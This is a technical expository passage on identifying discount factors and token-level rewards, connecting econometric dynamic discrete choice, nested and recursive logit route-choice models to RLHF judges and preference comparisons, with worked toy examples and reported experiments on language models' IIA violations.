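Abbring and Daljord instead assume that an action has the same utility in two states, or that two different actions have the same utility. They also set the utility of the reference option to zero in every state. The 2019 working version of their paper includes an example from a study of Medicare drug insurance in the United States. Patients paid 25% of their drug costs while their total spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who cares only about the present would cut back when the price rises, while one who looks ahead would start buying less as her spending approaches $2,510. The restriction is that a given purchase is worth the same to her at two levels of spending below $2,510, which one can defend from general knowledge about patients and prices.

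The drawback is that the equation may now have several solutions. When K has zero utility, repeated substitution gives

log [ π(a | s) / π(K | s) ] = r(s, a) + γ [ m(s+a) − m(s+K) ] + γ² [ m(s+a+K) − m(s+K+K) ] + …

The higher powers of γ appear because the value of taking K next depends on what could follow it. If r(s, a) is the same in two states, subtracting the two equations removes it and leaves γ as the only unknown, but the resulting equation is no longer linear. Abbring and Daljord prove that it has finitely many solutions once we exclude values of γ arbitrarily close to one. This requires that either the observed log-odds differ between the two states or the part of the equation linear in γ is not zero. If the problem has a final period, the number of solutions is at most the number of periods from the earlier of the two dates to the end.

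They construct an example with three states and two options in which both 0.34 and 0.95 solve the equation. This happens because an impatient person can respond to a large change in prospects exactly as a patient person responds to a small one, and the size of the change also depends on γ. For the same data, the restriction on current values would give a single answer, 0.31. So the restriction on utility, though easier to defend, narrows down γ less.

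The two restrictions coincide in some problems. When Harold Zurcher replaced an engine, the old engine's mileage stopped mattering, so the higher powers of γ drop out and at most one discount factor fits. But we would still need two mileages at which a bus costs the same to run, and Abbring and Daljord concede that this assumption is questionable.

In theory, adding a second restriction on utility can remove the false solutions. In one of their examples, one restriction allows discount factors of 0.17 and 0.90, another allows 0.07 and 0.90, and only the true value, 0.90, satisfies both. But when they changed the choice probabilities by too little to show at two decimal places, the two equations had no common solution. An illustrative estimate of the identified set included all values from 0.10 to 0.28 and from 0.79 to 0.91.

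### Restrictions that choices can contradict

The unrestricted model fits any choices, but Abbring and Daljord show that an exclusion restriction makes some choices impossible for every γ between zero and one. In their three-state example, changing one choice probability from 0.49 to 0.48 eliminates both solutions. The restriction on current values still has a solution, which moves from 0.31 to 0.72.

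The toy writer shows that such a test can reject some false assumptions but not others. If B is worth zero everywhere, her choices imply that opening with A is worth 0.434 − 1.434γ. If we also assume that an opening A is worth the same as an A after another A, which is worth 2, then γ must be −1.09, so we can reject the assumption. If we instead assume that an opening A is worth the same as an A after a B, which is worth zero, then γ is 0.30, a plausible discount factor. But we built this writer with γ = 1. These assumptions are wrong, yet they fit her choices exactly, so observing more of her choices would never reveal the mistake. Abbring and Daljord conclude more generally that data cannot expose a false restriction if some set of utilities satisfies it and fits the data, so we have to defend the restriction on other grounds.

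### Assuming the shape of utility

Another way to restrict utility is to give it a formula. In *Joint analysis of the discount factor and payoff parameters*, Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) assume that utility is a weighted sum of known variables with unknown weights. For each candidate γ, they find the weights that come closest to reproducing the differences in value implied by the choices, then calculate the remaining error. If the error is zero at only one candidate, that candidate is the discount factor. They prove that the discount factor can generically be identified this way, and that the result does not depend on how one normalizes the weights that the data leave undetermined. Applying the method to the American cement industry, they obtained a discount factor within the range that economists usually assume.

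The method cannot work if every combination of state and option has its own weight, because the formula then imposes no restrictions. Rust met the same problem when he left running costs unrestricted. Abbring and Daljord worry that in such models we cannot easily tell how much of the answer comes from an economic argument and how much from a convenient formula.

Identification also depends on the distribution assumed for the preference shocks. According to Abbring and Daljord, Norets and Tang showed that even a model with parametric utility does not identify a single discount factor if the shocks may depart from that distribution. If we assume only conditional independence and continuity, every value between zero and one fits the data.

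Economic theory more often implies the direction of an effect than its formula. Hao and colleagues use restrictions of this kind, for example that profits rise with a crop's price or that costs increase at a growing rate. Equality restrictions can narrow the discount factor to a few possible values, and inequality restrictions can narrow it to a range. The researchers studied crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023, on fields where farmers planted corn after corn about 40% of the time. Assuming that payoffs rise with market profitability, they found that the discount factor was between 0.681 and 0.848, below the values most studies assume.

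Their results also do not require setting one option's utility to zero in every state, and the toy writer shows why this is useful. Suppose we know only that A is never worth less than B after the same prefix, which is true of the late split we used to build her. If we also set B to zero everywhere, her opening choice implies that 0.434 − 1.434γ cannot be negative, so γ is at most 0.30. This bound is wrong because B is actually worth 1 after an opening B.

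### Using dates and histories

If utility does not change over time, an analyst can compare the same person in the same state at two dates. If the data include the last period, the analyst can infer differences in current utility directly from the choices made then. The analyst can then use the same utilities for the period before and attribute the remaining difference in behaviour to the future. Abbring and Daljord treat this popular argument as an exclusion restriction in which time is the excluded variable.

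*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice with Backward Autoregressions* (Liu and Lin, 2026) shows that the discount factor can be identified without data from the last period. In the main example, a firm decides whether to repair a machine that is either in good condition or worn. Liu and Lin compare the log-odds of repair at consecutive dates for a machine in the same condition. The immediate payoff cancels, leaving γ multiplied by an unknown change in the value of the future. They calculate that change from another comparison, using a third date.

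In their numerical example, the probability of repairing a machine in good condition rises from 0.2515 at the first date to 0.2719 at the second and 0.3363 at the third. The log-odds of repair are 0.1057 lower at the first date than at the second. The later choices and the known rates of wear imply a gap of 0.1321γ, so γ = 0.1057/0.1321 = 0.80. The choices for a worn machine give the same answer. With more states, the calculation may need more dates. But if the choice probabilities in each state never change, every discount factor fits again.

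These methods require the same state to occur at different times. That never happens in a tree of prefixes, because each added token creates a new prefix. To apply the methods to text, we would have to assume that much of the prefix does not matter, for example that a token's reward depends only on the few tokens before it.

In *Identification of Intertemporal Preferences in History-Dependent Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Schiraldi and Levy (2020) point out that standard methods ignore the order of a person's choices, provided the same pairs of states and choices occur. They prove that this order can identify the discount factor if past choices affect either later utility or which options are available, and if this dependence goes back at least two periods. Simple switching costs, which depend only on the previous choice, are often not enough.

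Schiraldi and Levy also need some part of utility to be known, or to stay the same, across histories, so text does not satisfy this condition just because the prefix contains the entire history. If a token can have an entirely new reward after every prefix, no part of its reward stays fixed for us to compare across histories.

Changing the available options is more promising if we can observe a writer as she writes. Suppose we tell the toy writer in advance that she may not follow an opening A with another A. The soft value of continuing after A then falls by 2.127, because B is the only option left. If the rule does not affect how much she likes the opening itself, her log-odds of opening with A fall by 2.127γ. Dividing that fall by 2.127 gives γ. The experiment would not work on a judge, who chooses only between finished responses.

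### Present bias

So far the weight on future utility has shrunk by the same factor at every step, but people often seem to discount the immediate future more steeply. In an example from Thaler, people who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Economists often represent this with a present-bias factor κ, which makes the weights 1, κγ, κγ², κγ³ and so on. A κ below one lowers the value of everything in the future relative to the present, but the trade-off between two future dates depends only on γ.

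Fang and Wang (2015) applied a model of this kind to decisions about mammograms, adding a measure of how far people anticipate their own future bias. They stated that enough exclusion restrictions identify all the parameters for almost all data sets that the model can generate. In *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"* (2019), Abbring and Daljord objected to the meaning of "almost all". Fang and Wang's definition allows exceptions that have zero volume in the space of all conceivable data. But their model has more equations than unknowns, so under the condition that their proof relies on, the whole set of data sets that the model can generate has zero volume. The permitted exceptions therefore include every data set that the model can generate.

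Abbring and Daljord illustrate this with two tiny models. In one, the data are two numbers that both equal an unknown *a*, so we can read *a* off the data. In the other, the data are three numbers that all equal a₁ + a₂, so we cannot separate a₁ from a₂. Both models count as identified under Fang and Wang's definition. The criticism shows that the proof fails, but it does not show that the parameters cannot be identified. Abbring and Daljord later wrote, with Iskhakov, that Fang and Wang's model may be identified.

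That later paper, *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025), assumes that people correctly foresee their own bias. With two suitable exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs of κ and γ fit. However, the two factors play nearly the same role in the equations, so an analyst can estimate their product precisely but each one much less precisely. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov suggest looking for direct evidence of preference reversals, or for people who restrict their own future options, such as a saver who locks money away.

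### Stated choices

Economists can also ask people what they would choose. Dubé, Hitsch and Jindal (2014) identified discounting from these stated choices, which are the econometric data closest to preference labels. Komarova and colleagues list that paper among studies that use variables affecting future but not current utility. Stated choices suit this method well because the researcher can write two questions that describe the same situation today and different situations next year, instead of having to find such a pair in observed data.

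Like a survey respondent, a judge of responses compares options that someone else has written, and we can choose which pairs to show. A survey about the future can date its outcomes, as Thaler's question about apples does. But the judge reads both responses in full before deciding, so a token's position doesn't affect when the judge receives anything. We can move a token, but that generally changes the meaning of the text. To learn the discount factor γ from such a change, we have to assume that the reward stays the same.

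### Moving a token

The simplest version of this assumption is that a token's reward depends on neither its position nor its prefix. Let A always be worth *a* and B always be worth *b*. Then

R(AB) − R(BA) = (a + γb) − (b + γa) = (1 − γ)(a − b)

R(AA) − R(BB) = (1 + γ)(a − b)

Dividing the first line by the second removes the rewards:

(AB − BA) / (AA − BB) = (1 − γ) / (1 + γ)

where each response stands for its return. Suppose the two differences are 0.1 and 1.9, so that the judge prefers AB to BA with probability 0.525 and AA to BB with probability 0.87. Then γ = (1.9 − 0.1) / (1.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, and A is worth 1 more than B. The judge has told us the discount factor by slightly preferring to have the better token first.

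We would need about 1,600 comparisons of AB with BA to distinguish a probability of 0.525 from 0.5 by two standard errors. If γ were 0.99, the probability would be about 0.5025 and we would need about 160,000.

The original toy judge violates the restriction. AB is worth 1 less than BA, while AA is worth 1 more than BB, so the ratio is −1 and no value of γ fits. We could also have seen this from the second token, which matters after an opening A but not after an opening B.

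Most real text would fail for the same reason. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so if each word always had the same reward, a judge with γ = 1 would be indifferent between them in every context. Any preference between them would look like discounting. A judge who dislikes scrambled sentences because they don't make sense would then seem impatient.

A narrower restriction is more believable. We could put the same spelling mistake at different places in a long answer and assume that it has the same reward, before discounting, in each place. If the mistake lowers the return by 0.5 at one position and by 0.3 ten tokens later, then γ^10 = 0.6 and γ is about 0.95. With three or more positions, we could also check whether the weights fall by a constant factor or follow a pattern like present bias. But perhaps the judge finds an early mistake more annoying because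 it makes a bad first impression. We could describe that as a larger negative reward or as a larger weight on early tokens, and we could not tell from the comparisons which is right.

### What γ = 1 assumes

RLHF's usual choice of γ = 1 doesn't limit which returns can be represented, because some table of token rewards reproduces any set of returns. It becomes a substantive assumption when someone compares rewards at different positions. Suppose that a judge's weights fall by 1% per token and that the same mistake carries an undiscounted penalty of 1 wherever it occurs. An analyst who assumed γ = 1 would assign a penalty of 1 to the mistake in the first token but only 0.37 to the same mistake a hundred tokens later. These penalties would fit the judge's verdicts perfectly, but they would make the later mistake look much less serious.

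The choice of discount factor also matters if we learn rewards with one discount factor and then use them with another. Skalse and Abate (2025) study this problem for rewards inferred from a person's behaviour in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising then has a reward of −16, and the benefits that follow have a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, with weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

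A model of such a person can have her stick to her original plan, fail to foresee that she will change her mind, or foresee it and never buy the membership. Skalse and Abate define a softmax version of each model, in which she chooses with some randomness. For the models in which she does not bind herself to a plan, Skalse and Abate work out exactly which rewards lead to the same behaviour, and the result is a modified form of potential shaping.

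They then ask whether the ambiguity matters when we use the inferred rewards with a different discount function. It matters in nearly every environment where the person's actions affect what happens next. Whenever the two discount functions weight the next step differently relative to the present, another reward function explains the person's behaviour equally well but implies different behaviour under the new function. If the new function is ordinary exponential discounting, even the optimal behaviour can differ.

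The toy writer shows how this happens even without hyperbolic discounting. Of the tables that fit her choices with γ = 1, one puts all the reward on the last token, and another makes B worth zero everywhere and gives an opening A a reward of −1. AA has the highest return in both. If we keep the tables but use γ = 0.4, A is still the better opening in the first, where AA is worth 0.8 and the best response that opens with B is worth 0.4. In the second, B becomes the better opening, because AA is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2 while BA and BB are worth zero. Neither table is safe to use with a discount factor other than the one we assumed when we recovered it.

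## Nested choices and choices among whole paths, 1978 to 2026

So far we have assumed, for convenience, that the writer's shocks are independent and have the same spread at every prefix, and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model whichever two responses it compares. If these assumptions are wrong, we may get the returns wrong even before we divide them among tokens. We also haven't explained how the writer's token-by-token logit is related to the judge's logit over whole responses. Economists who study how drivers choose routes have worked out when the two are equivalent.

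### Options that resemble each other

If a judge picks the best response from a menu by a logit formula, the chance of picking *y* is exp R(y) divided by the sum of exp R over the menu, where R is a response's return. The odds between two responses depend only on their own returns, so adding or removing a third response doesn't change them. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In a random utility model, people choose the option with the highest utility, part of which looks random to the analyst. According to *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), the logit is the only such model with IIA.

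The property fails when options resemble each other. In an example from *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a model has to guess people's favourite pet. Half of them prefer dogs and half prefer cats, so they split evenly between "dog" and "cat". If we add "feline" as a third option, the cat lovers should divide between the two words for the same animal, and half of the people should still pick "dog". A logit that gives all three words the same reward instead predicts a third for each, because it treats people's liking for "cat" and for "feline" as unrelated, although anyone who likes one will like the other. Almost any sentence has many near-copies of this kind.

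IIA restricts pairwise comparisons even though each one has no third option. Within a menu of three responses, the odds of the first against the third always equal the odds of the first against the second times the odds of the second against the third. Under IIA, each of these odds stays the same when the judge sees only the two responses being compared. The odds from separate pairwise comparisons must therefore multiply in the same way, as we saw they do under Bradley–Terry.

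Xu and colleagues showed how inaccurate a logit can become when it is trained on choices from larger menus. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, collecting concise answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also replaced the human judges, and it chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each of 800 training queries contained one answer from each model, a reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each query contained one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, its accuracy fell below 50%. The three GPT-4 answers split the 70%, so each was chosen about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer was chosen 30% of the time. The experiment was small and its judges were simulated, but the arithmetic would be the same with people.

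Xu and colleagues found that ordinary RLHF largely avoids this problem as long as it compares responses in pairs, but methods that treat a response's log-probability as its reward do not. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that a model can phrase in 10 ways, and 40% prefer an idea that it can phrase in 100 ways. To match those 3-to-2 odds whenever the two ideas are compared, the model must make each phrasing of the popular idea 1.5 times as probable as each phrasing of the other. It then expresses the popular idea only 15/(15 + 100), or 13%, of the time. So a response's probability may be a poor guide to how much people like it, because that probability also depends on how many similar responses there are.

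### Nests

The nested logit lets similar options share some of their noise. Pham and Mai (2026), in *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models*, trace it to Williams in 1977 and to Daly and Zachary in 1978, and McFadden derived it in 1978 as one of a larger family of models. The analyst first sorts the options into groups, or nests. Each nest has a dissimilarity parameter λ, usually between zero and one, and its value is

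I = λ log Σ exp(R(y)/λ),

where the sum runs over the options in the nest. This is the same log-sum as the soft value of a prefix, with noise of scale λ. The model then works as if the judge chose in two stages. The probability of choosing a nest is proportional to exp I, and the probability of choosing *y* within it is exp((R(y) − I)/λ).

With λ = 1 everywhere, multiplying the probabilities from the two stages gives the plain logit. As λ falls, the correlation between the shocks to options in the same nest rises. It equals 1 − λ², or 0.75 when λ = 0.5. If we put "cat" and "feline" in one nest and give every word a return of zero, the nest is worth λ log 2 and the probability of choosing "dog" is 1/(1 + 2^λ). That is 33% when λ = 1, 41% when λ = 0.5, and close to 50% when λ is close to zero.

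IIA still holds inside each nest, but not between options in different nests. A response loses more of its share to a near-copy than to something quite different. But the analyst has to decide which options belong together. For text, an obvious choice is to group responses that begin with the same tokens, because they already form a tree.

### Routes through a network

Route choice has the same tree-like structure and almost the same practical difficulty, because a driver crossing a city has more possible routes than anyone can list. Researchers used to generate a sample of plausible routes and fit a choice model to those, but the estimates then depended on how they had drawn the sample. Listing every option is even harder for text, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token responses.

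*A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) avoids listing routes by modelling the driver as choosing one link of the road network at a time. Each link has its own utility, which may fall with travel time, for example, plus an independent Gumbel shock. At each junction the driver weighs the next link together with the expected value of continuing from there. This model, the recursive logit, is Rust's model of sequential choice with γ = 1 and a destination where the trip ends.

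Researchers in machine learning had arrived at the same model separately. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, point out that it is equivalent to the maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart and colleagues applied to taxi routes in 2008, on a network of 300,000 links. The methods differed mainly in how they calculated the value of continuing, which Fosgerau and colleagues did exactly. If z = exp(V/μ) at each link, where μ is the scale of the shocks, the log-sum equation becomes a system of linear equations in z, as Mai, Bui and colleagues (2022) set out in *Estimation of Recursive Route Choice Models with Incomplete Trip Observations*. The linear system is useful for road networks because drivers can go round in circles, which makes the number of possible routes infinite. A tree of prefixes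 has no loops, so we can calculate the values by working backwards from the end.

### From tokens to whole responses

Fosgerau and colleagues proved that choosing link by link in this way is the same as choosing once among all complete routes by a logit. The proof takes only a few lines, and we can write it for text by replacing links with tokens. Suppose γ = 1 and the shocks have scale μ at every prefix. The probability of each token is

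π(a | s) = exp[ (r(s, a) + V(s+a) − V(s)) / μ ].

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(y) = (1/μ) Σₜ [ r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) ].

Each soft value between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus sign when the writer arrives at the prefix and once with a minus sign when she leaves it. They all cancel. The value at the end of the text is zero, which leaves

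log P(y) = [ R(y) − V(s₀) ] / μ.

V(s₀) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the probability of a response is proportional to exp(R(y)/μ). This is a logit over complete responses. *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (Tran, Mai and Ha, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate the likelihood of an observed route.

For the toy writer, the terms exp R(y) are 7.39 for AA, 1 for AB, and 2.72 each for BA and BB, or 13.83 in all. So she writes AA 53% of the time, AB 7%, and BA and BB 20% each. Multiplying her token probabilities gives the same figures. For instance, she opens with A 61% of the time and follows it with a second A 88% of the time, so she writes AA 53% of the time. She writes AA 2.7 times as often as BA, which matches the judge's odds of 2.7 to 1 for preferring AA to BA.

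So if γ = 1 and there is one noise scale, we learn nothing more about her rewards by observing her token by token than we would from the judge's verdicts. We can calculate her three log-odds of 0.434, 2 and 0 from three differences between returns, and vice versa.

A softmax language model and a logit over whole responses can therefore be the same model. We can always make them match exactly by defining the return of each response as the log of its probability. This works for any set of positive probabilities, so we learn nothing from it about what anyone prefers. The result of Fosgerau and colleagues is more informative because it starts from a given set of token rewards and shows that the choices depend on them only through their sum.

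### When the cancellation fails

The proof requires γ = 1. If the writer discounts, each V(sₜ₊₁) has a weight of γ and no longer cancels the term that follows it. With the late split's rewards and γ = 0.5, the log of the ratio of how often she writes AA to how often she writes BA is 0.78, whereas the discounted returns differ by 0.5. Zimmermann and Frejinger list a discounted recursive logit, which Oyama and Hato introduced in 2017. It is easier to compute, but a route's utility is no longer just the sum of its links' utilities.

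It also matters when the writer learns her shocks. The totals for AA and AB both include the shock to the first A, so a passing liking for that token raises both, as in a nest. But the writer chooses the first token before she sees the shocks to the second, so she compares expected values at that point. If she knew every shock in advance and picked the response with the highest total, her choices would generally not follow the plain logit.

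Users of language models often change the sampling temperature, the constant that divides the model's token scores before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy writer's log-odds double to 0.868, 4 and 0, and the log of the ratio of AA's probability to BA's becomes 1.54. Halving μ in the logit over whole responses would make it 2. The results differ because changing the temperature does not recalculate the value of continuing, so the scores still include the soft values from the original noise.

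Removing a response has a similar effect. Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*, study drivers who face limits such as an electric car's battery charge. They show that when a driver takes the limit into account, her choices follow a logit over the routes that remain possible. Her options at a junction then depend on how she got there, so they add how much of the limit she has used to the state. Nothing has to be added to a prefix, because it already contains its own history.

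Two procedures that agree exactly on the full set of responses can disagree sharply when one response is removed. Suppose we forbid the toy response AA. A writer who takes the ban into account opens with A only 16% of the time and writes AB a little over a third as often as BA, as the original returns imply. Software that only blocks the second A when it comes up doesn't change the first token's probabilities. It opens with A 61% of the time, always followed by B, so AB is about three times as common as BA.

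### Noise that varies by prefix

Like a logit over whole routes, the recursive logit wrongly treats the shocks to two routes as unrelated even when the routes differ by only one side street. *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2015) relaxes IIA by allowing the noise scale to vary from link to link. The driver still chooses one link at a time.

Take a text of two tokens, and let μ₀ be the scale at the prompt and μ₁ the scale at the next prefix. The log-probability of a response is now

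log P(y) = [ r(s₀, a₀) + V(s₁) − V(s₀) ] / μ₀ + [ r(s₁, a₁) − V(s₁) ] / μ₁.

The value V(s₁) appears twice, divided once by μ₀ and once by μ₁. If these scales differ, a multiple of V(s₁) remains, so the probability of the response depends on what else the writer could have written after the same opening, as well as on the response's return.

If the toy writer's scale is 0.5 after an opening A and one everywhere else, her log-odds of a second A after that opening rise from 2 to 4, because the reward gap is still 2 but the noise is half as large. The soft value of that prefix falls from 2.127 to 0.5 log(e⁴ + 1) = 2.009, and her log-odds of opening with A fall from 0.434 to 0.316.

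We can't detect this using only her choices from the full menu. An analyst who assumed a single scale would find rewards that fit all three log-odds exactly, and would conclude that a second A is worth 4 more than a B, when the true difference is 2.

Earlier we suggested finding γ by forbidding the writer from following an opening A with another A. That experiment also works only if the noise has the same scale at both choices. With the new scale, the ban lowers the value of opening with A by 2.009. An analyst who assumed unit noise would calculate a loss of 4.018 from the writer's 98% chance of adding a second A. Her log-odds of opening with A would fall by only half that much, so he would conclude that γ = 0.5, although she doesn't discount at all. The experiment measures γ multiplied by the ratio of the two noise scales.

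Varying scales also slow estimation, because they make the equations for the soft values nonlinear. Zimmermann and Frejinger report a study of cyclists' routes on a network of 42,384 links in which the plain model took about an hour to estimate and the nested model took 336 hours.

### Pairs that share a prefix

A judge's passing moods plausibly affect how they rate parts of a response. If the judge is in the mood for an ambitious opening, this helps AA and AB equally, so it does not affect the choice between them, but it does affect the choice between AA and BA. The judge would then be less noisy when comparing responses that share a beginning.

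A nested logit describes such a judge if we put AA and AB in one nest with λ = 0.5. When the judge compares only two responses from different nests, each is alone in its nest, and the value of a nest with one member is that member's return, whatever λ is. So the log-odds for AA over BA are 2 − 1 = 1, and the log-odds for BA over AB are 1 − 0 = 1. For AA over AB, which share a nest, they are (2 − 0)/0.5 = 4. Under Bradley–Terry, the third log-odds would be the sum of the first two, which is 2.

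The table compares this judge with one who has a single noise scale. The last column gives the log of the ratio between the probabilities that a nested judge would pick each of the two responses from a menu of all four. The writer whose noise has a scale of 0.5 after an opening A has the same ratios.

| Comparison | One noise scale | λ = 0.5, only these two on offer | λ = 0.5, all four on offer |
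|---|---|---|---|
| AA over AB | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| AA over BA | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| BA over AB | 1 | 1 | 3.01 |

The odds in the bottom row violate IIA. The odds for BA over AB are about 2.7 to 1 when the judge sees only those two, and about 20 to 1 when all four are available. Adding AA makes AB less likely to be chosen, because when the judge favors an opening A, AA is nearly always the better choice.

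For longer texts, we can let the noise scale differ at every prefix. If a judge compares two responses, the log-odds are the difference between their returns divided by the scale at the last prefix they share. After that prefix, each response has only one way to continue, so the later noise scales have no effect.

This gives a simple test of Bradley–Terry. For two responses that share a prefix and a third that does not, we add the log-odds of the two comparisons that involve the third and divide by the log-odds between the first two. The result is λ, which here is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. Under Bradley–Terry it should be 1. With 200 comparisons of each pair, the gap between 4 and 2 would have a standard error of about 0.6, so it would be easy to detect. We can repeat the calculation with BB as the third response. If λ came out different, the nested model would be wrong as well.

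The test can't measure the noise after an opening B, because BA and BB have equal returns and the judge is indifferent between them for any value of λ. Real judges could also give a ratio above one. For example, someone who skims two long answers that differ by a single word may miss the difference and choose almost at random. Pham, Mai and Hoang (2025), in *On the Estimation of Multinomial Logit and Nested Logit Models*, note that analysts have to keep the dissimilarity parameters within valid bounds. A ratio above one is outside the usual bounds.

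A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model and overlooks λ gets returns that depend on which pairs the judge compared, as happens whenever a Bradley–Terry model fits poorly. Suppose the judge with λ = 0.5 sees all six pairs equally often. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model then puts AA ahead of AB by 2.36, though the true gap is 2. If the judge sees AA against AB sixteen times as often as each of the other pairs, the estimate rises to 3.4. A developer who collected only pairs with a shared beginning would get an estimate of 4, and could not compare it with an estimate from another prefix, where the noise might differ.

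But even when we know λ, the judge's verdicts depend only on returns, so the late and early splits imply the same log-odds in every cell of the table. A better model of the noise improves our estimates of the returns, but it doesn't help us determine how each return is divided among the tokens.

### Judges who disagree

The ratio we called λ has another possible explanation. Developers usually pool comparisons from many people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, the pooled verdicts do not, in general, follow it, so no single set of returns reproduces them.

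We can see this in the toy example if half of the judges add 3 to the usual return of any response that opens with A, and the other half subtract 3. All the judges still prefer AA to AB by 2, so the pooled log-odds for that pair are 2. For AA over BA, the first group has log-odds of 4 and the second has −2. These correspond to probabilities of 98% and 12%, which average to 55%, or log-odds of about 0.2. The pooled log-odds for BA over AB are also about 0.2, with the groups reversed. So the test gives λ = (0.2 + 0.2)/2 = 0.2, although no judge has correlated noise.

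The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the second token. If one judge with nested noise produced these verdicts, AA would be better than AB by only 0.4, and the log-odds would be 2 because there is little noise between them. If the verdicts came from a pool of judges who disagree about openings, AA is better than AB by 2 for each judge. Anonymous comparisons of these three pairs fit both explanations equally well. We could tell the explanations apart if we knew which comparisons came from the same person, because each judge in the pool would be consistent in how much they like an opening A.

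Shirali and colleagues likewise find that nobody can learn the average reward across groups from anonymous comparisons. Even knowing that the same person made two of the comparisons allows some improvement. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result by Qin and colleagues, that pairwise comparisons do not identify the mix of preferences in a population and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

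Developers instead learn something like a Borda count from pooled comparisons, which is the chance that a randomly chosen judge prefers a response to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimization ranks responses this way when it has unlimited data. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data. In one of their examples, two equally large groups rate three responses, and one group loves the first while the other loves the second. Even if everyone's preferences stay the same, raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher.

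A single language model acting as the judge may have similar inconsistencies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested for strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if a judge tends to prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it must prefer *x* to *z* at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. The condition failed significantly for every combination of model and dataset. The paper concludes that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the results.

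That rules out Bradley–Terry for those judges, but it doesn't show that they have several orderings, because a nested judge has a single set of returns and can still break the condition. Suppose we raise the return of AB to 1.2 and keep λ = 0.5. The log-odds are then 1.6 for AA over AB and 0.2 for AB over BA, but only 1 for AA over BA, where the condition requires at least 1.6. It would be useful to know whether the failures are concentrated among similar responses, as they would be if the noise were nested.

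### Measuring IIA in a single token

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured IIA directly in twelve language models. They asked each model to choose between two investment portfolios by writing one token, A or B. Each portfolio had an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. They then added a third portfolio, C, with a lower expected return and a higher standard deviation than either, and checked whether the odds of choosing A over B had changed. For the seven models with public weights, they read the token scores, using 930 prompts for this test. For the other five, they mostly estimated the odds from repeated answers. They also swapped the portfolios' positions to remove any preference for a particular position.

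If we keep the prompt fixed and only forbid the token C, a softmax always satisfies IIA, because the odds between A and B depend only on their two scores. The experiment instead adds a description of a third portfolio to the prompt, which can change the scores of A and B. It therefore tests whether the model values A and B the same way when the menu changes.

The log-odds usually moved. Buchanan and Foster measured this with an index that equals 1 if the log-odds stay the same and falls towards zero as they move. The average score ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 (8B), with GPT-4o at 0.301 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet at 0.503. In a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means the log-odds moved by 1.1, enough to turn even odds into 3 to 1. The models' rankings were fairly stable, much more so than the strengths of their preferences. Every model always favoured a portfolio with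 a higher return and lower risk, and cycles among three portfolios were rare. But Bradley–Terry needs the strengths to recover the size of a return gap.

Buchanan and Foster call IIA the weakest of the six properties they tested, but eleven of their twelve models did worse at treating identical portfolios alike. When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label over the other. Buchanan and Foster suggest that this position bias and the violations of IIA occur together, but the evidence is thin, since the two scores have a correlation of only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, scored zero for treating identical portfolios alike and 0.802 for IIA.

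The index also penalises strong preferences. If a third option changes every gap in value by 10%, the log-odds will move further in a model whose log-odds are already large. Gemma 4 had the largest response to differences in value and the lowest IIA score, and Llama 3.1 (8B) had the smallest response and the highest score. Buchanan and Foster found the same pattern when they fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) towards the same attitude to risk but with different strengths of preference. As they doubled and then quadrupled the strength, the IIA score fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then to 0.496.

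But training can reduce the problem. For a model trained to be nearly neutral about risk, adding terms that rewarded consistent odds across menus, along with other changes to the training, raised the score from 0.355 to 0.948. The models were choosing between portfolios and answered without reasoning first, so the scores may not carry over to a model that compares two essays. One could test this by showing the same judge two responses with and without a third, and having some of the third responses share a prefix with one of the pair.

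## What comparisons of complete sequences reveal, from 2017

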